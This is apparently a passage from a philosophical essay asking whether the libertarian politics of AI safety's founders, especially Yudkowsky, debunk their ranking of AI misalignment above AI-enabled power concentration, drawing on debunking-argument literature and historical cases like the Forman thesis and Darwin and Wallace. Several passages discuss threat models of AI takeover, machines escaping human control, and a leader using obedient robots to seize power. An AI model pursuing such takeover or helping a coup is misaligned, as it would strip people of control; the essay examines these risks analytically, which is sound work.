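White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless case. He believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his reason for it. So a belief isn't suspicious just because it has a cause, and the worry arises only when the cause isn't also a reason for the belief.

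The standard example of that worry comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. (The distinction is between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth also depends on the world.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which disturbed him.

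White doubts that the fact about Oxford adds anything. As Vavova describes his argument in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Cohen should instead be bothered that equally able people considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. This disagreement would be just as troubling whatever its cause. White also thinks that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without outside proof that they are reliable, because demanding such proof would leave them with almost no beliefs.

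If he is right, the founders' politics may be largely a distraction. Ines presumably already knew that intelligent people rank the dangers differently, and she should have allowed for that. Hearing about the extropian mailing list changes neither her argument nor the amount of disagreement. Colin may learn something, but only if he thought the founders spoke for everyone who had studied the question.

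Vavova thinks this goes too far. If a dictator brainwashed an entire population into complete agreement, a citizen who found out would still have reason to doubt what he believed. On her view, disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence that someone has made a mistake. But she denies that every irrelevant influence is damaging, because everyone's beliefs have been subject to some.

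In her main example, a volunteer in an experiment watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. An email then explains that half the volunteers saw a video with hidden cues, which primed them to read the data in a particular way. The researchers can't tell her which half she was in. She may have read the data well, but there is an even chance that she didn't. It would be absurd for her to reply that pets obviously do help, so she was lucky and the priming can't have misled her. The experimenter, however, can reasonably say that she is glad nobody primed her, because although somebody might have, she has no evidence of it.

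Vavova concludes from this that, to the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something, they should revise their confidence accordingly, as far as they can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. People need to respond only when there is positive evidence of error. They don't need a guarantee that they are reliable, which nobody could provide for all their beliefs at once.

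Colin can apply this test easily, since he has no argument to set aside. If the political explanation is true, the people he trusted were responding partly to something that isn't evidence about how machines behave, and he should be less confident. He also resembles Cohen, because if he had joined a campus group that worried about corporate power, he would probably believe what its members believe. Vavova thinks Cohen had something to worry about because he considered Harvard and Oxford equally good. She allows that he could have relaxed if, say, the professors at Harvard had been far more charismatic and their students more easily led. Colin can relax too if he has a similar reason to think the other group is a worse judge of AI, as long as the reason isn't simply that it disagrees with him.

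Ines's belief looks less secure here than it did before. The volunteer in the experiment had also examined the evidence, and Cohen knew the arguments for his view. Being able to check an argument doesn't protect against an influence that affects the checking. But Ines can check some steps in ways that don't depend much on what seems plausible to her, such as whether companies are building AI systems that pursue long-term goals. She can't look up whether a system that sought power would get it, and if the founders' writings taught her to find that likely, she should be somewhat less sure of it. Her confidence should still fall by less than Colin's.

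Vavova seems right about the dictator, but White's argument is a useful warning against counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already become less confident because experts disagree shouldn't make the full adjustment again after learning that politics explains the disagreement.

### Origins that vindicate

An origin can also count in favour of something. Queloz is mainly interested in concepts, values and ways of doing things, which can be better or worse suited to people's purposes but aren't true or false. An account of how such a practice arose may give reasons to keep it, reasons to drop it, or neither. In the last case he calls the practice "rationally contingent", meaning that its history gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. He doesn't consider this a criticism, because people can properly continue with practices they haven't justified against every alternative.

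A practice's history supports it most clearly when the practice arose to solve a problem that people still have. Many attempts to support a practice this way fail because conditions have changed, which Queloz, following Nicholas Smyth, calls "continuity failure". On one account, morality arose in groups of 50 to 150 people, where anyone who cheated a neighbour would soon have to face him again. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what morality does in a city, where most people are strangers.

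A friendly historian could give a similar account of the founders. Around 2000 hardly anyone was studying how to control a superintelligent machine, and a small group of technically minded people could do more about that than about the constitution. Their politics may have helped, since people who don't look to universities or governments for approval are freer to work on a problem that both ignore. This history isn't established, but if true, it would support the founders' decision to put misalignment first at the time. If Colin puts misalignment first today because they did, he has to show that the same conditions still hold. Ines argues from what companies are building now, so she doesn't need to show this.

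### Whether a priority is easier to debunk

Putting misalignment first depends on values as well as facts, because it involves judging how bad human extinction would be compared with life under a permanent dictatorship.

On the factual side, a ranking is easier to overturn than a belief because a small distortion can reverse it. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and the chance of a lasting human tyranny at 8%, then discovers that political bias had added three percentage points to the first figure. The corrected figure of 7% puts takeover below tyranny, but it is still alarming enough to support the belief that an AI takeover is a serious danger.

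The values are much harder to debunk. Kahane points out that debunking a value presupposes objectivism, the view that there are facts about value for people to get wrong. If there are no such facts, a founder whose politics made him mind extinction more than tyranny has not got any of them wrong. If there are, the argument is hard to limit to the founder's values, because the critics' attachment to freedom and equality has a history too. Kahane argues that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will force people to revise their values radically, not just drop the one or two that the debunker dislikes.

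Practices that take their authority from their own past are an important exception. Queloz gives the example of apostolic succession, the Catholic doctrine that the clergy's spiritual authority comes down from the Apostles through an unbroken line of bishops. A historian who found a break in the line would be challenging the doctrine directly, not committing the genetic fallacy. The same can be true of a research field. If its members tell newcomers to trust its priorities because the founders compared the dangers carefully and impartially, then evidence that the founders never made the comparison refutes that claim. Colin accepted the priority for roughly that reason. But Ines may put misalignment first partly because she minds extinction more than tyranny, and that part of her ranking doesn't depend on what the founders did.

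So a priority is easier to cast doubt on than a factual belief, but harder to prove wrong. The critics can probably show that the founders' ranking was one of several that reasonable people might have chosen. To show that it was the wrong one, they would need to compare the dangers.

### The same treatment for the critics

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor complained that his colleagues looked for social causes only when a belief was false, as if true beliefs needed no explanation. His "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge required symmetry, which meant explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. It also required reflexivity, which meant that sociologists should be willing to explain their own beliefs in the same way. Bloor proposed these as rules for explaining beliefs, not for deciding which are true. But anyone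 who uses an explanation to judge a belief needs them even more, because a critic who explains the founders' priority by their politics and his own by the facts has already assumed that he is right.

The critics' habit of explaining ideas by their holders' place in society owes a lot to Marx, and their habit of looking for hidden motives owes a lot to Freud. If this history discredited their method, the defenders' favourite objection, the genetic fallacy, would be open to a similar charge. Queloz cites the philosopher Margaret Crouch, who argues that people formulated the genetic fallacy largely in opposition to the assumptions behind Marxist and Freudian explanations. Neither history shows whether the method or the objection is sound.

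A person's biography can also be used either to discredit their beliefs or to support them. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Torres is a former longtermist. A critic could say that Gebru distrusts technology companies because one of them treated her badly, and that Torres has a convert's hostility to old friends. A more sympathetic reader could say that the same events taught Gebru how a company handles criticism and gave Torres inside knowledge of the movement. The founders deserve equal generosity, because their years among people who longed for superintelligence may have taught them how little those people had thought about controlling it.

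Someone who worries about AI-enabled power concentration, such as a coup, may have inherited the left's traditional distrust of corporations or the libertarian distrust of government. Some of the recent interest in the problem comes from effective altruism, for instance through 80,000 Hours, whose co-founder William MacAskill also helped start that movement. If coming from effective altruism counted against worrying about misalignment, it would count against this worry too. Some people with this worry will be like Colin and fear a coup because a careers adviser told them to, while others will be like Ines and able to explain how a leader with obedient machines could do without soldiers and civil servants.

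Judging both sides by the same standard can still favor one of them, just as a court can question two witnesses under the same rules and believe only one. Examining both histories might show that the founders reasoned mainly from politics and the critics mainly from evidence, or the other way round. Only after that examination could someone say that one side's history gives more reason to trust its beliefs than the other's.

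### What people actually treat as debunking

Plunkett and colleagues studied whether people think a belief's origin counts against it, which is a separate question from whether it should. They ran five experiments with American adults recruited online. In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns from a brain scan that a certain region was active when he expressed a belief, such as that there is a God or that killing animals for food is wrong. Some read that activity in the region usually accompanies true beliefs, some that it usually accompanies false ones, and others only that the region is associated with beliefs on that subject. All of them then rated how the news should affect Michael's confidence, on a scale from −3 to 3.

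The average answer was 1.36 when the brain region was associated with true beliefs and −0.40 when it was associated with false ones, which is sensible. But it was 0.83 when people learned only that the region was associated with beliefs on the subject. That is odd, because learning which part of the brain handles religion is not evidence that God exists.

Plunkett and colleagues suspected that people had assumed Michael's brain was working normally and had taken this as a sign that he was right. In the second experiment, they told 107 people that activity in the region was unrelated to whether a belief was true. The average was still 0.75 when the region was working "normally" and −0.06, effectively zero, when it was working "abnormally". A third experiment with 258 people used explanations from genetics and psychology as well as neuroscience, and found a similar but smaller gap, 0.34 against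 −0.17. In the fourth, they asked 196 people about brain activity linked to belief in God. The average was 0.39 if the activity came from a system doing what it had evolved to do, and −0.45 if it came from a defect. Whether the activity was common or rare made no difference.

People therefore seem to treat a healthy origin as a sign of truth and a defective one as a sign of error, even without evidence that either is connected to the truth. This may help explain the appeal of calling the founders a cult, since "cult" suggests that something has gone wrong in the believers' minds. None of the experiments used political explanations, so this is a guess. Plunkett and colleagues also excluded about half the participants in the third and fourth experiments, mostly for failing questions about what they had read, though the main results were the same with everyone included.

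In the fifth experiment, the most relevant to this dispute, 539 people answered questions about an imaginary discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism by normal or abnormal brain activity. The questions included whether they would accept the finding and whether someone should replicate it first. Atheists were more sceptical of the abnormal explanation than of the normal one when it explained atheism, and less sceptical of it when it explained belief in God. Theists showed no clear difference. At least some people set a lower standard for explanations that embarrass the other side, which gives anyone who finds the political explanation convincing a reason to ask whether equally good evidence about their own politics would convince them.

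### A checklist for the causal tests

*Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (Hopster 2018) argues that the best evolutionary debunking arguments rely on substantial claims about how moral judgements evolved, contrary to philosophers who think such arguments hardly depend on the details of evolution. The political explanation depends at least as heavily on claims about what happened to a few dozen people between 1996 and 2014.

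The evidence about them may never be conclusive. *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* describes a similar position in ethics, where we lack the evidence to choose between origin stories that would debunk morality and stories that wouldn't, and suggests that this uncertainty could itself lead to scepticism. Vavova's volunteer was uncertain too, and an even chance that the video had primed her was enough to matter. A one-in-fifty chance would have mattered much less. The tests therefore don't have to prove the political explanation, but before it counts for much against someone's decision to put misalignment first, they should make each of these reasonably likely:

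1. The founders held the relevant political views before they settled on misalignment.
2. With the same evidence about AI and different politics, they would have paid noticeably more attention to power concentration.
3. Their politics did more than help them to notice good reasons.
4. The case for the first three points doesn't assume that power concentration is the greater danger.
5. The person in question relies on the founders' judgement, or on a sense of what is plausible that came from them.
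6. The same tests would do less damage to the case for putting power concentration first.

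## Testing against the dated record

If the founders' politics caused their focus on misalignment, the politics must have come first. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described another test, the method of concomitant variations, which relies on the fact that changing a cause usually changes its effect. If libertarian politics caused the founders' threat model, a founder who changed his politics should have changed his threat model too. And if a founder's threat model changed while his politics stayed the same, something else must have caused the change.

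Passing these tests proves little, because many events occur in the right order without being connected. Historians of physics have used dates to argue about a similar claim for fifty years, and they have made most of the mistakes that a critic of AI safety could make.

### Forman and the German physicists

In 1971 the historian Paul Forman argued that German culture after the First World War led physicists to give up causality, by which he meant the principle that the present state of the world fixes what happens next. Quantum mechanics, developed in 1925 and 1926, predicts only the probability that an atom will do one thing or another. Most physicists came to believe that they had to give up causality because of how atoms behave. Forman thought that many Germans had wanted to drop it before they had a theory that required doing so.

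*The Forman Thesis* (Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler, 2011) summarises Forman's account of the period. After Germany's defeat, educated people turned against rationality, materialism and the belief in progress. Many read Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West*, which linked causality with death and destiny with life. Physicists, who had enjoyed great prestige before the war, now stood for much of what the public disliked. Forman claimed that they tried to regain their standing by giving up causality, the part of physics that people disliked most.

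Forman's evidence came largely from public lectures in which German professors explained their subjects to audiences from the whole university. *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (Kojevnikov, 2022) describes how he found several prominent physicists and mathematicians who told such audiences, years before 1925, that they were ready to abandon or restrict causality. *Mecánica cuántica acausal socialmente determinada* (Cala Vitery and Pohl Valero, 2008) quotes his claim that the campaign against causality began quite suddenly after 1918 and won substantial acceptance among German physicists before an acausal theory existed to justify it. These dates fit the cultural explanation and count against its main rival, that quantum mechanics persuaded physicists to give up causality, since that theory didn't exist in 1921.

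The historian John Hendry replied in 1980. He agreed that physicists knew how much the public disliked causality, but argued that atomic physics had already given them strong reasons to doubt it before 1925. He also thought that only a handful of physicists had rejected it. *Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics* (2012), a conference paper, reports his further argument that historians should look at the physicists' scientific work and private letters. Public lectures are less reliable evidence because a lecturer may flatter his audience.

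P. Kraft and P. Kroes objected in 1984 that Forman had projected a later idea back in time. Physicists began to treat quanta and acausality as connected only after 1927. Before that, the main puzzle about quanta was whether nature is continuous or moves in steps. A physicist who said in 1921 that quanta had thrown his subject into crisis may not have been talking about causality.

The most direct challenge to the dates concerns the Viennese physicist Franz Exner, whom Forman had counted among the earliest converts to indeterminism. In *Franz Serafin Exner's Indeterminist Theory of Culture* (2002), Michael Stöltzner argues that Exner believed the basic laws of nature to be indeterministic long before quantum mechanics. *Causality, realism and the two strands of Boltzmann's legacy* (Stöltzner 2003) traces a Viennese tradition of indeterminism back to Ludwig Boltzmann's lectures on gas theory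 in the 1890s. If he is right, some physicists worked in a tradition open to indeterminism before Germany lost the war. Forman has not conceded the point. In 2021 he began a fellowship at CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, to work on *An Empirico-Critical Examination of "Vienna Indeterminism"*.

Erwin Schrödinger is a difficult case for both sides. He publicly opposed causality in 1922, and in 1924 he welcomed Niels Bohr's theory that atoms conserve energy only on average. In early 1926 he published wave mechanics, his own version of quantum theory. In a letter that August, which Kojevnikov quotes, he wrote that he no longer liked to assume that individual events are "absolutely random", an idea he said he had championed four years earlier. German culture had hardly become more favorable to causality in those four years, so his new theory more likely explains the change. But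 Kojevnikov points out that wave mechanics let him claim another quality the public admired, *Anschaulichkeit*, which roughly means being easy to picture. The culture may therefore have influenced the view he adopted, even though it did not prompt him to change his mind.

According to Kojevnikov, historians of science now widely accept that culture can influence scientists' conclusions, but they still argue about how strongly it did so here. Even Hendry allowed that the culture had "caused" physicists' attitudes in some weak sense.

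### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky is the best founder to test in this way, because he changed his mind about AI and wrote a great deal while doing so. Many of the dates below come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of the organization formerly called the Singularity Institute. Others come from three of his works: *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length guide to designing a benevolent AI; *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a short memoir; and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), an essay supporting an international ban on superintelligence.

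| Date | His view of AI | Evidence of his politics |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Writes "Staring into the Singularity" at the age of 17 | Libertarian, by his own account thirty years later |
| July 2000 | Co-founds the Singularity Institute to build a superhuman AI | Gap: he posts his plans to the extropian mailing list, but that is not a statement of his views |
| June 2001 | Writes that a badly designed AI would endanger humanity's future, but still means to build one | Marks regulation as a bad policy |
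| Late 2002 | Decides that his earlier plans would have been fatal, and stops | Complains of legal problems with the US drug regulator |
| 2004 | Proposes an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster | Gap |
| 2005 to 2022 | Continues to put misalignment first | Gap |
| 2023 | Calls for an international ban, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence | Wants states to enforce the ban, with airstrikes if necessary |
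| April 2026 | The same | Still counts himself among the libertarians |

Accounts of the institute's purpose in 2000 seem to conflict. In 2024 the institute said its founders had wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. If so, Yudkowsky began with almost the opposite of his later threat model. But the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and "Friendly" was his word for an AI that helps people and doesn't harm them. He may have already seen the problem at the founding, or someone may have chosen the wording a little later, since American charities fill in these forms after the year has ended.

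By June 2001 he had certainly seen the danger. In *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that the harm from getting the design wrong could be arbitrarily large, and he advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain an advanced AI by force. He still planned to build one. In the memoir he explains that he had noticed the danger without really believing in it, much as a teenager knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had grown up loving technology and thought of the future as "indestructible".

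He writes that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done if they had worked. He decided to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to write code, which lost him status among people who wanted to see programs. The reasons he gives are technical and don't include politics. He had come to understand optimisation better, and he saw how few possible AI designs would be safe.

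There is little evidence about his politics in these years, but all of it suggests libertarian views. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* puts a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" (giving up the technology), and a plus sign beside "Selective Support". One of his short summaries of what a Friendly AI should achieve includes an end to involuntary "coercion". In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations try to enhance human intelligence, given enough money and "some way to resolve all the legal problems with the FDA", although many people who are not libertarians also complain about the FDA.

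The threat model changed a great deal between 2000 and 2003, but as far as anyone can tell, his politics didn't. A technical discovery could therefore explain why he changed his mind when he did, but his politics can't. This counts against the simplest version of the political explanation, that libertarians fear machines because they are libertarians, since he was apparently a libertarian even when he was in a hurry to build the machine.

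It counts less against the version that a critic should defend. That version compares Yudkowsky with an imaginary founder who had the same beliefs about AI and different politics, and it could be true even if his politics never moved. As with Schrödinger, something else may have set off the change while a steady influence affected where he ended up. Once he saw that his project could end in disaster, he looked for the fault in the design of the machine. A social democrat might have looked at the project as well, and asked who had authorised a few people in their twenties to build it. (But the few people were Yudkowsky and his friends, and a social democrat in that position might have been just as slow to ask.)

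The political explanation also passes its hoop test, though narrowly. Only his 2026 recollection clearly places his politics before his concern about misalignment. The earliest dated evidence of his view on regulation is from June 2001, in the same work that sets out the danger of misalignment at length.

The dates are stronger evidence against the idea that a rich donor bought the priority. Peter Thiel began matching donations to the institute in December 2005, about three years after the change of mind, and joined its board of advisors the following February. His money therefore can't have started the priority, though it may have helped it spread.

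### What the founders wrote about control

The founders did write about who would control a powerful AI, and sorting those passages is more useful than counting them. In some, a founder treats control by a small group as a real danger. In others, he raises the possibility but gives a reason for setting it aside, or doesn't mention it even though it is relevant to his subject.

Yudkowsky treated the people building the AI as a danger as early as 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he imagined a perfect Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. People would have more reason to trust its philosophy than theirs. The robots that surround the White House for Dr Reeves are working properly by Shah and colleagues' standard, which is the developer's intent, but by Yudkowsky's they are not Friendly at all, however faithfully they obey him.

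A critic who says that the founders chose misalignment over power concentration is therefore open to the objection that Kraft and Kroes made to Forman. The two dangers are separate categories now, but in 2001 the goal of making AI Friendly covered part of both. Some of the present neglect of people like Reeves may have begun later, when researchers changed their goal from "good for humanity" to "does what the developer wants".

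Yudkowsky made the point more openly in his 2004 paper, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He wanted the AI to follow humanity's wishes partly to stop its programmers from hijacking humanity's future, and partly to remove any motive to fight over who wrote its goals. Bostrom also took the danger seriously, and listed a repressive world regime among the possible existential catastrophes in a 2002 paper. In 2006 he discussed what he called a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. He thought such an order could prevent wars and arms races, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation.

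These passages rule out the claim that the founders never thought about power, but they also give the critic some support. Yudkowsky's protection against bad programmers is a design that good programmers would choose to build. Reeves would not choose it, and *Creating Friendly AI* counts regulation, the obvious way to make him build it, among the bad policies. Someone who distrusted political remedies would probably answer a question about power this way, but so would a programmer of any politics, so the answer is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence for the critic's explanation.

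Yudkowsky's clearest passage raising the danger and setting it aside is also from 2004. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He answered that he would worry about terrorists when he had finished worrying about well-meaning researchers with venture capital. He thought both groups would lose control of what they built, with the same result, and that the researchers were much more likely to build an AI first.

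This is the control argument, recorded two years after he changed his mind and long before critics began to explain the field by its politics, so he didn't invent it to answer them. But in the same passage he also complained that such questions give people an excuse to go back to shouting about politics. A critic can fairly quote that as a sign that he did not want to think about the subject.

His silences are harder to interpret. In the memoir he writes at some length about AI projects racing one another, but the disaster he describes is always a careless project killing everyone. He doesn't consider that a careful project might succeed and then rule. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he discusses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis by name. He presents Musk's safety plan as hopeless, and says that if Hassabis tried to shut down his laboratory, Google would replace him. He doesn't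 mention the possibility that one of them might keep control of a superintelligence and use it.

The control argument explains these silences as well as his politics would. His comparisons of different kinds of owner are more informative, and they don't support the idea that trust in markets made him overlook private power. In 2004 he thought researchers with venture capital were a more urgent danger than terrorists. In 2026 he wrote that AI company founders and their investors "have been selected to be blind to difficulties". He would not have written either if he had trusted companies to handle AI. But he accuses them of incompetence, whereas the critics complain that he overlooked their ambition.

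### From research to treaties

In *TIME* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and said that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he proposes that states gather all the specialised chips that run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the others would bomb it.

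This is a remarkable proposal from someone who grew up on the writer P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky says that he first drew the libertarian lesson, that government is violence. He now adds a distinction. The force behind a good law is predictable, and people can avoid it by obeying, whereas nobody can plan around a bandit. He expects his "fellow old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians" to roll their eyes at this. (Robert Heinlein wrote science fiction popular with libertarians, and a liberaltarian is roughly a libertarian with liberal sympathies.)

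He presents the ban as consistent with his politics. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he thinks the matter is by default between them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he thinks cities and countries can try different laws and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks only treaties will help, and he puts superintelligence in that class.

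Other libertarians can reach a similar conclusion from property rights. A factory owner who poisons his neighbours' air has taken something from them and should pay for it. On the same principle, a company that puts everyone's life at risk should compensate everyone beforehand, because no one would be alive to sue after an extinction. No company could afford that if the risk of extinction were substantial, so it would have to stop. A strict libertarian would prefer to enforce this without a state, for instance through private agreements, but might accept a treaty because states already exist.

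Yudkowsky's remedy changed completely while his threat model stayed the same. This is evidence against one part of the political explanation, the claim that technical remedies made misalignment the more attractive subject. By 2023 Yudkowsky and his institute had largely lost hope that technical research would succeed in time, and he was asking for a political remedy instead. If the appeal of technical solutions had been keeping misalignment at the top of his list, it should have moved down the list by then. It didn't, so his present fear must rest on something else.

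What first led him to the fear is a separate question. People often keep a belief after its original cause has gone, just as someone who moved to a city for a job may stay after losing it. By 2023 he had also spent twenty years arguing in public that misaligned AI would be a catastrophe, which would make it hard for anyone to change their position.

He also hasn't given up libertarianism, so his case doesn't test what happens when a founder does. He has softened a little, writing that politicians have sometimes turned out more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to expect. But his argument for the ban starts from libertarian premises, and a critic can reasonably say that his politics and his threat model have both stayed much the same, as the critic would predict.

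The ban also raises the question of power in a new form, since whoever supervised those data centres would control most of the world's advanced AI. To the objection that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, Yudkowsky replies that people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments then slowed the spread for decades without a tyranny. That is quite a good reason to reject the objection, but it doesn't address the risk that a supervisor decides to use the chips himself, a temptation that nuclear inspectors don't face in the same way.

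### Memories of the change

Two important entries in this chronology depend on Yudkowsky's memory. He described his late-2002 change of mind about six years after it happened, and his childhood politics about thirty years after.

Historians of quantum physics learned to be careful with such accounts. In the early 1960s a team that included Forman interviewed more than a hundred scientists who had taken part in the quantum revolution. Kojevnikov writes that the interviews contained much that was available nowhere else, but that the scientists had adjusted their memories to fit their later beliefs and often contradicted their own letters. Physicists traditionally credited Max Planck with introducing, in 1900, the idea that energy comes in separate units. Thomas Kuhn, who led the interviews, concluded from the documents that Planck accepted the idea reluctantly, and later than Einstein.

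Yudkowsky wrote *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* for readers he was teaching to reason better, and he ends it by saying that his training as a rationalist began with the realisation it describes. The story suits those readers, and writing for them may have made the change seem more sudden than it was. One reader who tried to date the realisation quoted Yudkowsky's remark about the FDA from 9 December 2002, but said he couldn't tell whether the remark came before or after it.

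People usually believe a witness who admits a mistake, since he has no obvious reason to make it up. Yudkowsky's admission is weaker evidence than most, because his readers admire people who admit mistakes. His memoir doesn't mention politics, but that doesn't show whether politics affected him, because an influence of the kind Mannheim described is hard to notice in oneself.

A historian could improve on this by using the archives of the mailing lists where he was posting at the time, the extropians' list and his own, SL4, which began in February 2000. The posts from 2000 to 2003 matter most, because any conclusive evidence for the critics' account would probably be among them. If he instead argued there that the owner of a superintelligence would lose control of it, the control argument would date from his change of mind rather than from two years later.

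## Testing against communities with other politics

The political explanation relies on a comparison between the founders and imaginary people who had the same beliefs about AI but different politics. Some socialists, liberals and scientists in a one-party state come fairly close to that description. They have written about machines that might escape human control, and a historian can check what worried them most. If they also put rogue machines first, the priority could probably have arisen without libertarians. The critics' case becomes stronger if they worried more about who would own the machines.

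The comparison can mislead. A community may have got its fear of misaligned machines from the founders, or from a book the founders had also read. It may also fear human tyrants more than misaligned machines. Historians of biology know the problem of shared reading well, because Darwin and Wallace are famous for discovering natural selection independently, but both had read Malthus.

### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

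In 1862 Karl Marx remarked in a letter that Darwin had recognised English society, with its competition and new markets, among the beasts and plants. Later writers developed this into the theory that Darwin projected capitalism onto nature and so made capitalism look natural. Alfred Russel Wallace poses a problem for this theory, since he also worked out natural selection and spent much of his life attacking capitalism.

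Alfred Russel Wallace wanted the state to own all land, set a high minimum wage and ban most lending at interest. In *The Strange “Laissez-Faire” of Alfred Russel Wallace*, Coleman asks how natural selection could be a disguised defence of capitalism if one of its discoverers thought that capital was "the tyrant and enemy of labour".

However, Wallace published these opinions long after 1858, the year he thought of natural selection. Using him as a test case requires knowing his politics in that year, and the evidence is mixed. He began to call himself a socialist only in 1889, and he remembered having been an individualist when he was young. But as a teenager he had spent his evenings at a "Hall of Science" run by followers of the socialist Robert Owen, and Greta Jones's article *Alfred Russel Wallace, Robert Owen and the theory of natural selection* (2002) argues that Owen's socialism is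 a good context for understanding Wallace's ideas about nature up to 1858.

The historian of science Gregory Radick considers the same case in *Is the theory of natural selection independent of its history?* (2003). He contrasts two views. On the independence thesis, Victorian culture helped Darwin to see early what people in other societies would have seen eventually. On the inseparability thesis, the theory depended on features of Victorian Britain that other societies lacked, and biology could have succeeded without it. Wallace's case seems to support the independence thesis, since he reached the same theory despite being poorer than Darwin and not having been to Cambridge.

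But both men had read Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations outgrow their food supply. Darwin read him in 1838, when the government was using Malthus's ideas to justify harsher treatment of the poor. Wallace read him a few years later and remembered the argument in 1858, while ill with a fever in the Malay Archipelago. Both men had also studied the geologist Charles Lyell, and Wallace had a copy of Darwin's 1845 *Journal of Researches* with him, which contains a Malthusian passage about extinction. Radick concludes that Wallace's case is a problem for the inseparability thesis but may not refute it.

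So two people with different politics can reach the same conclusion because they read the same author, but it also matters what they took from him. Coleman points out that Darwin and Wallace didn't need Malthus's economics, only his suggestion that not everyone who is born can survive to reproduce, which a socialist can accept as easily as a factory owner. If people with different politics share a fear of machines, a critic should find out where they got it and whether the source gave them an argument or a political attitude.

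Political labels can also oversimplify a writer's views. In *¿Qué es lo que queda de la interpretación marxista sobre Darwin?*, Radick (2018) objects to treating Malthus as a spokesman for the manufacturing middle class. Malthus agreed with the manufacturers about the poor, but he defended the tariffs on imported grain that kept landowners rich and made the manufacturers' workers more expensive to feed. Similarly, a critic who calls a writer a libertarian or a socialist still has to say what that writer thought about the kind of power in question.

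### Socialists between the wars

If libertarianism made the founders overlook the concentration of power, socialists with similar hopes for technology should have noticed it. Two British scientists had such hopes in the 1920s. The geneticist Haldane (1924) predicted in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* that biology would transform human life, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* in 1929.

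Haldane raised the fear of machines almost at once. He remembered a battle in 1915 in which the soldiers looked like the servants of the huge clouds of smoke around them. Then he asked whether the novelist Samuel Butler had been right to imagine machines reducing people to parasites and finally "ousting [them] from the mastery of this planet". Haldane, a socialist, was discussing a machine takeover 64 years before Max More published the first issue of *Extropy*.

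Haldane was less worried about human power. He expected industries to become so dependent on one another that a stoppage in one would paralyse a dozen others. Their owners would then care more about steady production than about profit, and under capitalism, key industries might even be handed to their workers to prevent strikes. He believed scientific progress would eventually make industrial injustice "self-destructive".

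This argument assumes that owners will always need workers. Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups begins by dropping that assumption, since a leader whose machines can do the work has no reason to fear a strike. Haldane can't be blamed for missing this in 1923. But his socialism didn't make him especially suspicious of the people who would control new technology, and in one respect it made him more hopeful about them.

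Bernal saw the danger more clearly but seems to have minded it less. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier 2024) describes his prediction that scientists would replace most of their bodies with machinery, link their brains together and become almost immortal. An "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" would lead the way. Ordinary people might end up in a human zoo, run so cleverly that they wouldn't know they were in one. Bernal thought enhanced humans might dominate or exterminate the rest, and he suggested moving the enhanced ones into space to avoid this. He wrote matter-of-factly about this extreme concentration of power.

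His politics at the time are uncertain, much like Wallace's in 1858. Bell and Taillandier call him an early convert to Marxism, while Verso Books' *Red Scientist* places the book "before and while he was becoming a Marxist".

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane's predictions within months. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) wrote that long experience of governments had taught him to fear that science would "promote the power of dominant groups". He was also on the left, and thought that only the owners would be free while economic power stayed in private hands.

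Russell wrote that ancient empires had to let provincial governors make most decisions, because orders travelled slowly and rulers could punish a disobedient governor only by fighting a civil war. The telegraph let rulers give orders from the centre, and railways let them send troops if anyone refused. Cheap printing and state schools made opinions more uniform. He expected physiologists to go further by giving the children of the powerful a disposition to command and the children of workers a disposition to obey. In Forethought's story, Dr Reeves does roughly the same to his machines, which is much easier than doing it to children.

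Russell also thought that scientists who wanted governments to breed better people mistakenly imagined that scientists like themselves would run the programme. He expected ordinary officials to run it and breed people who were convenient to rule. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, which only good programmers would choose to build.

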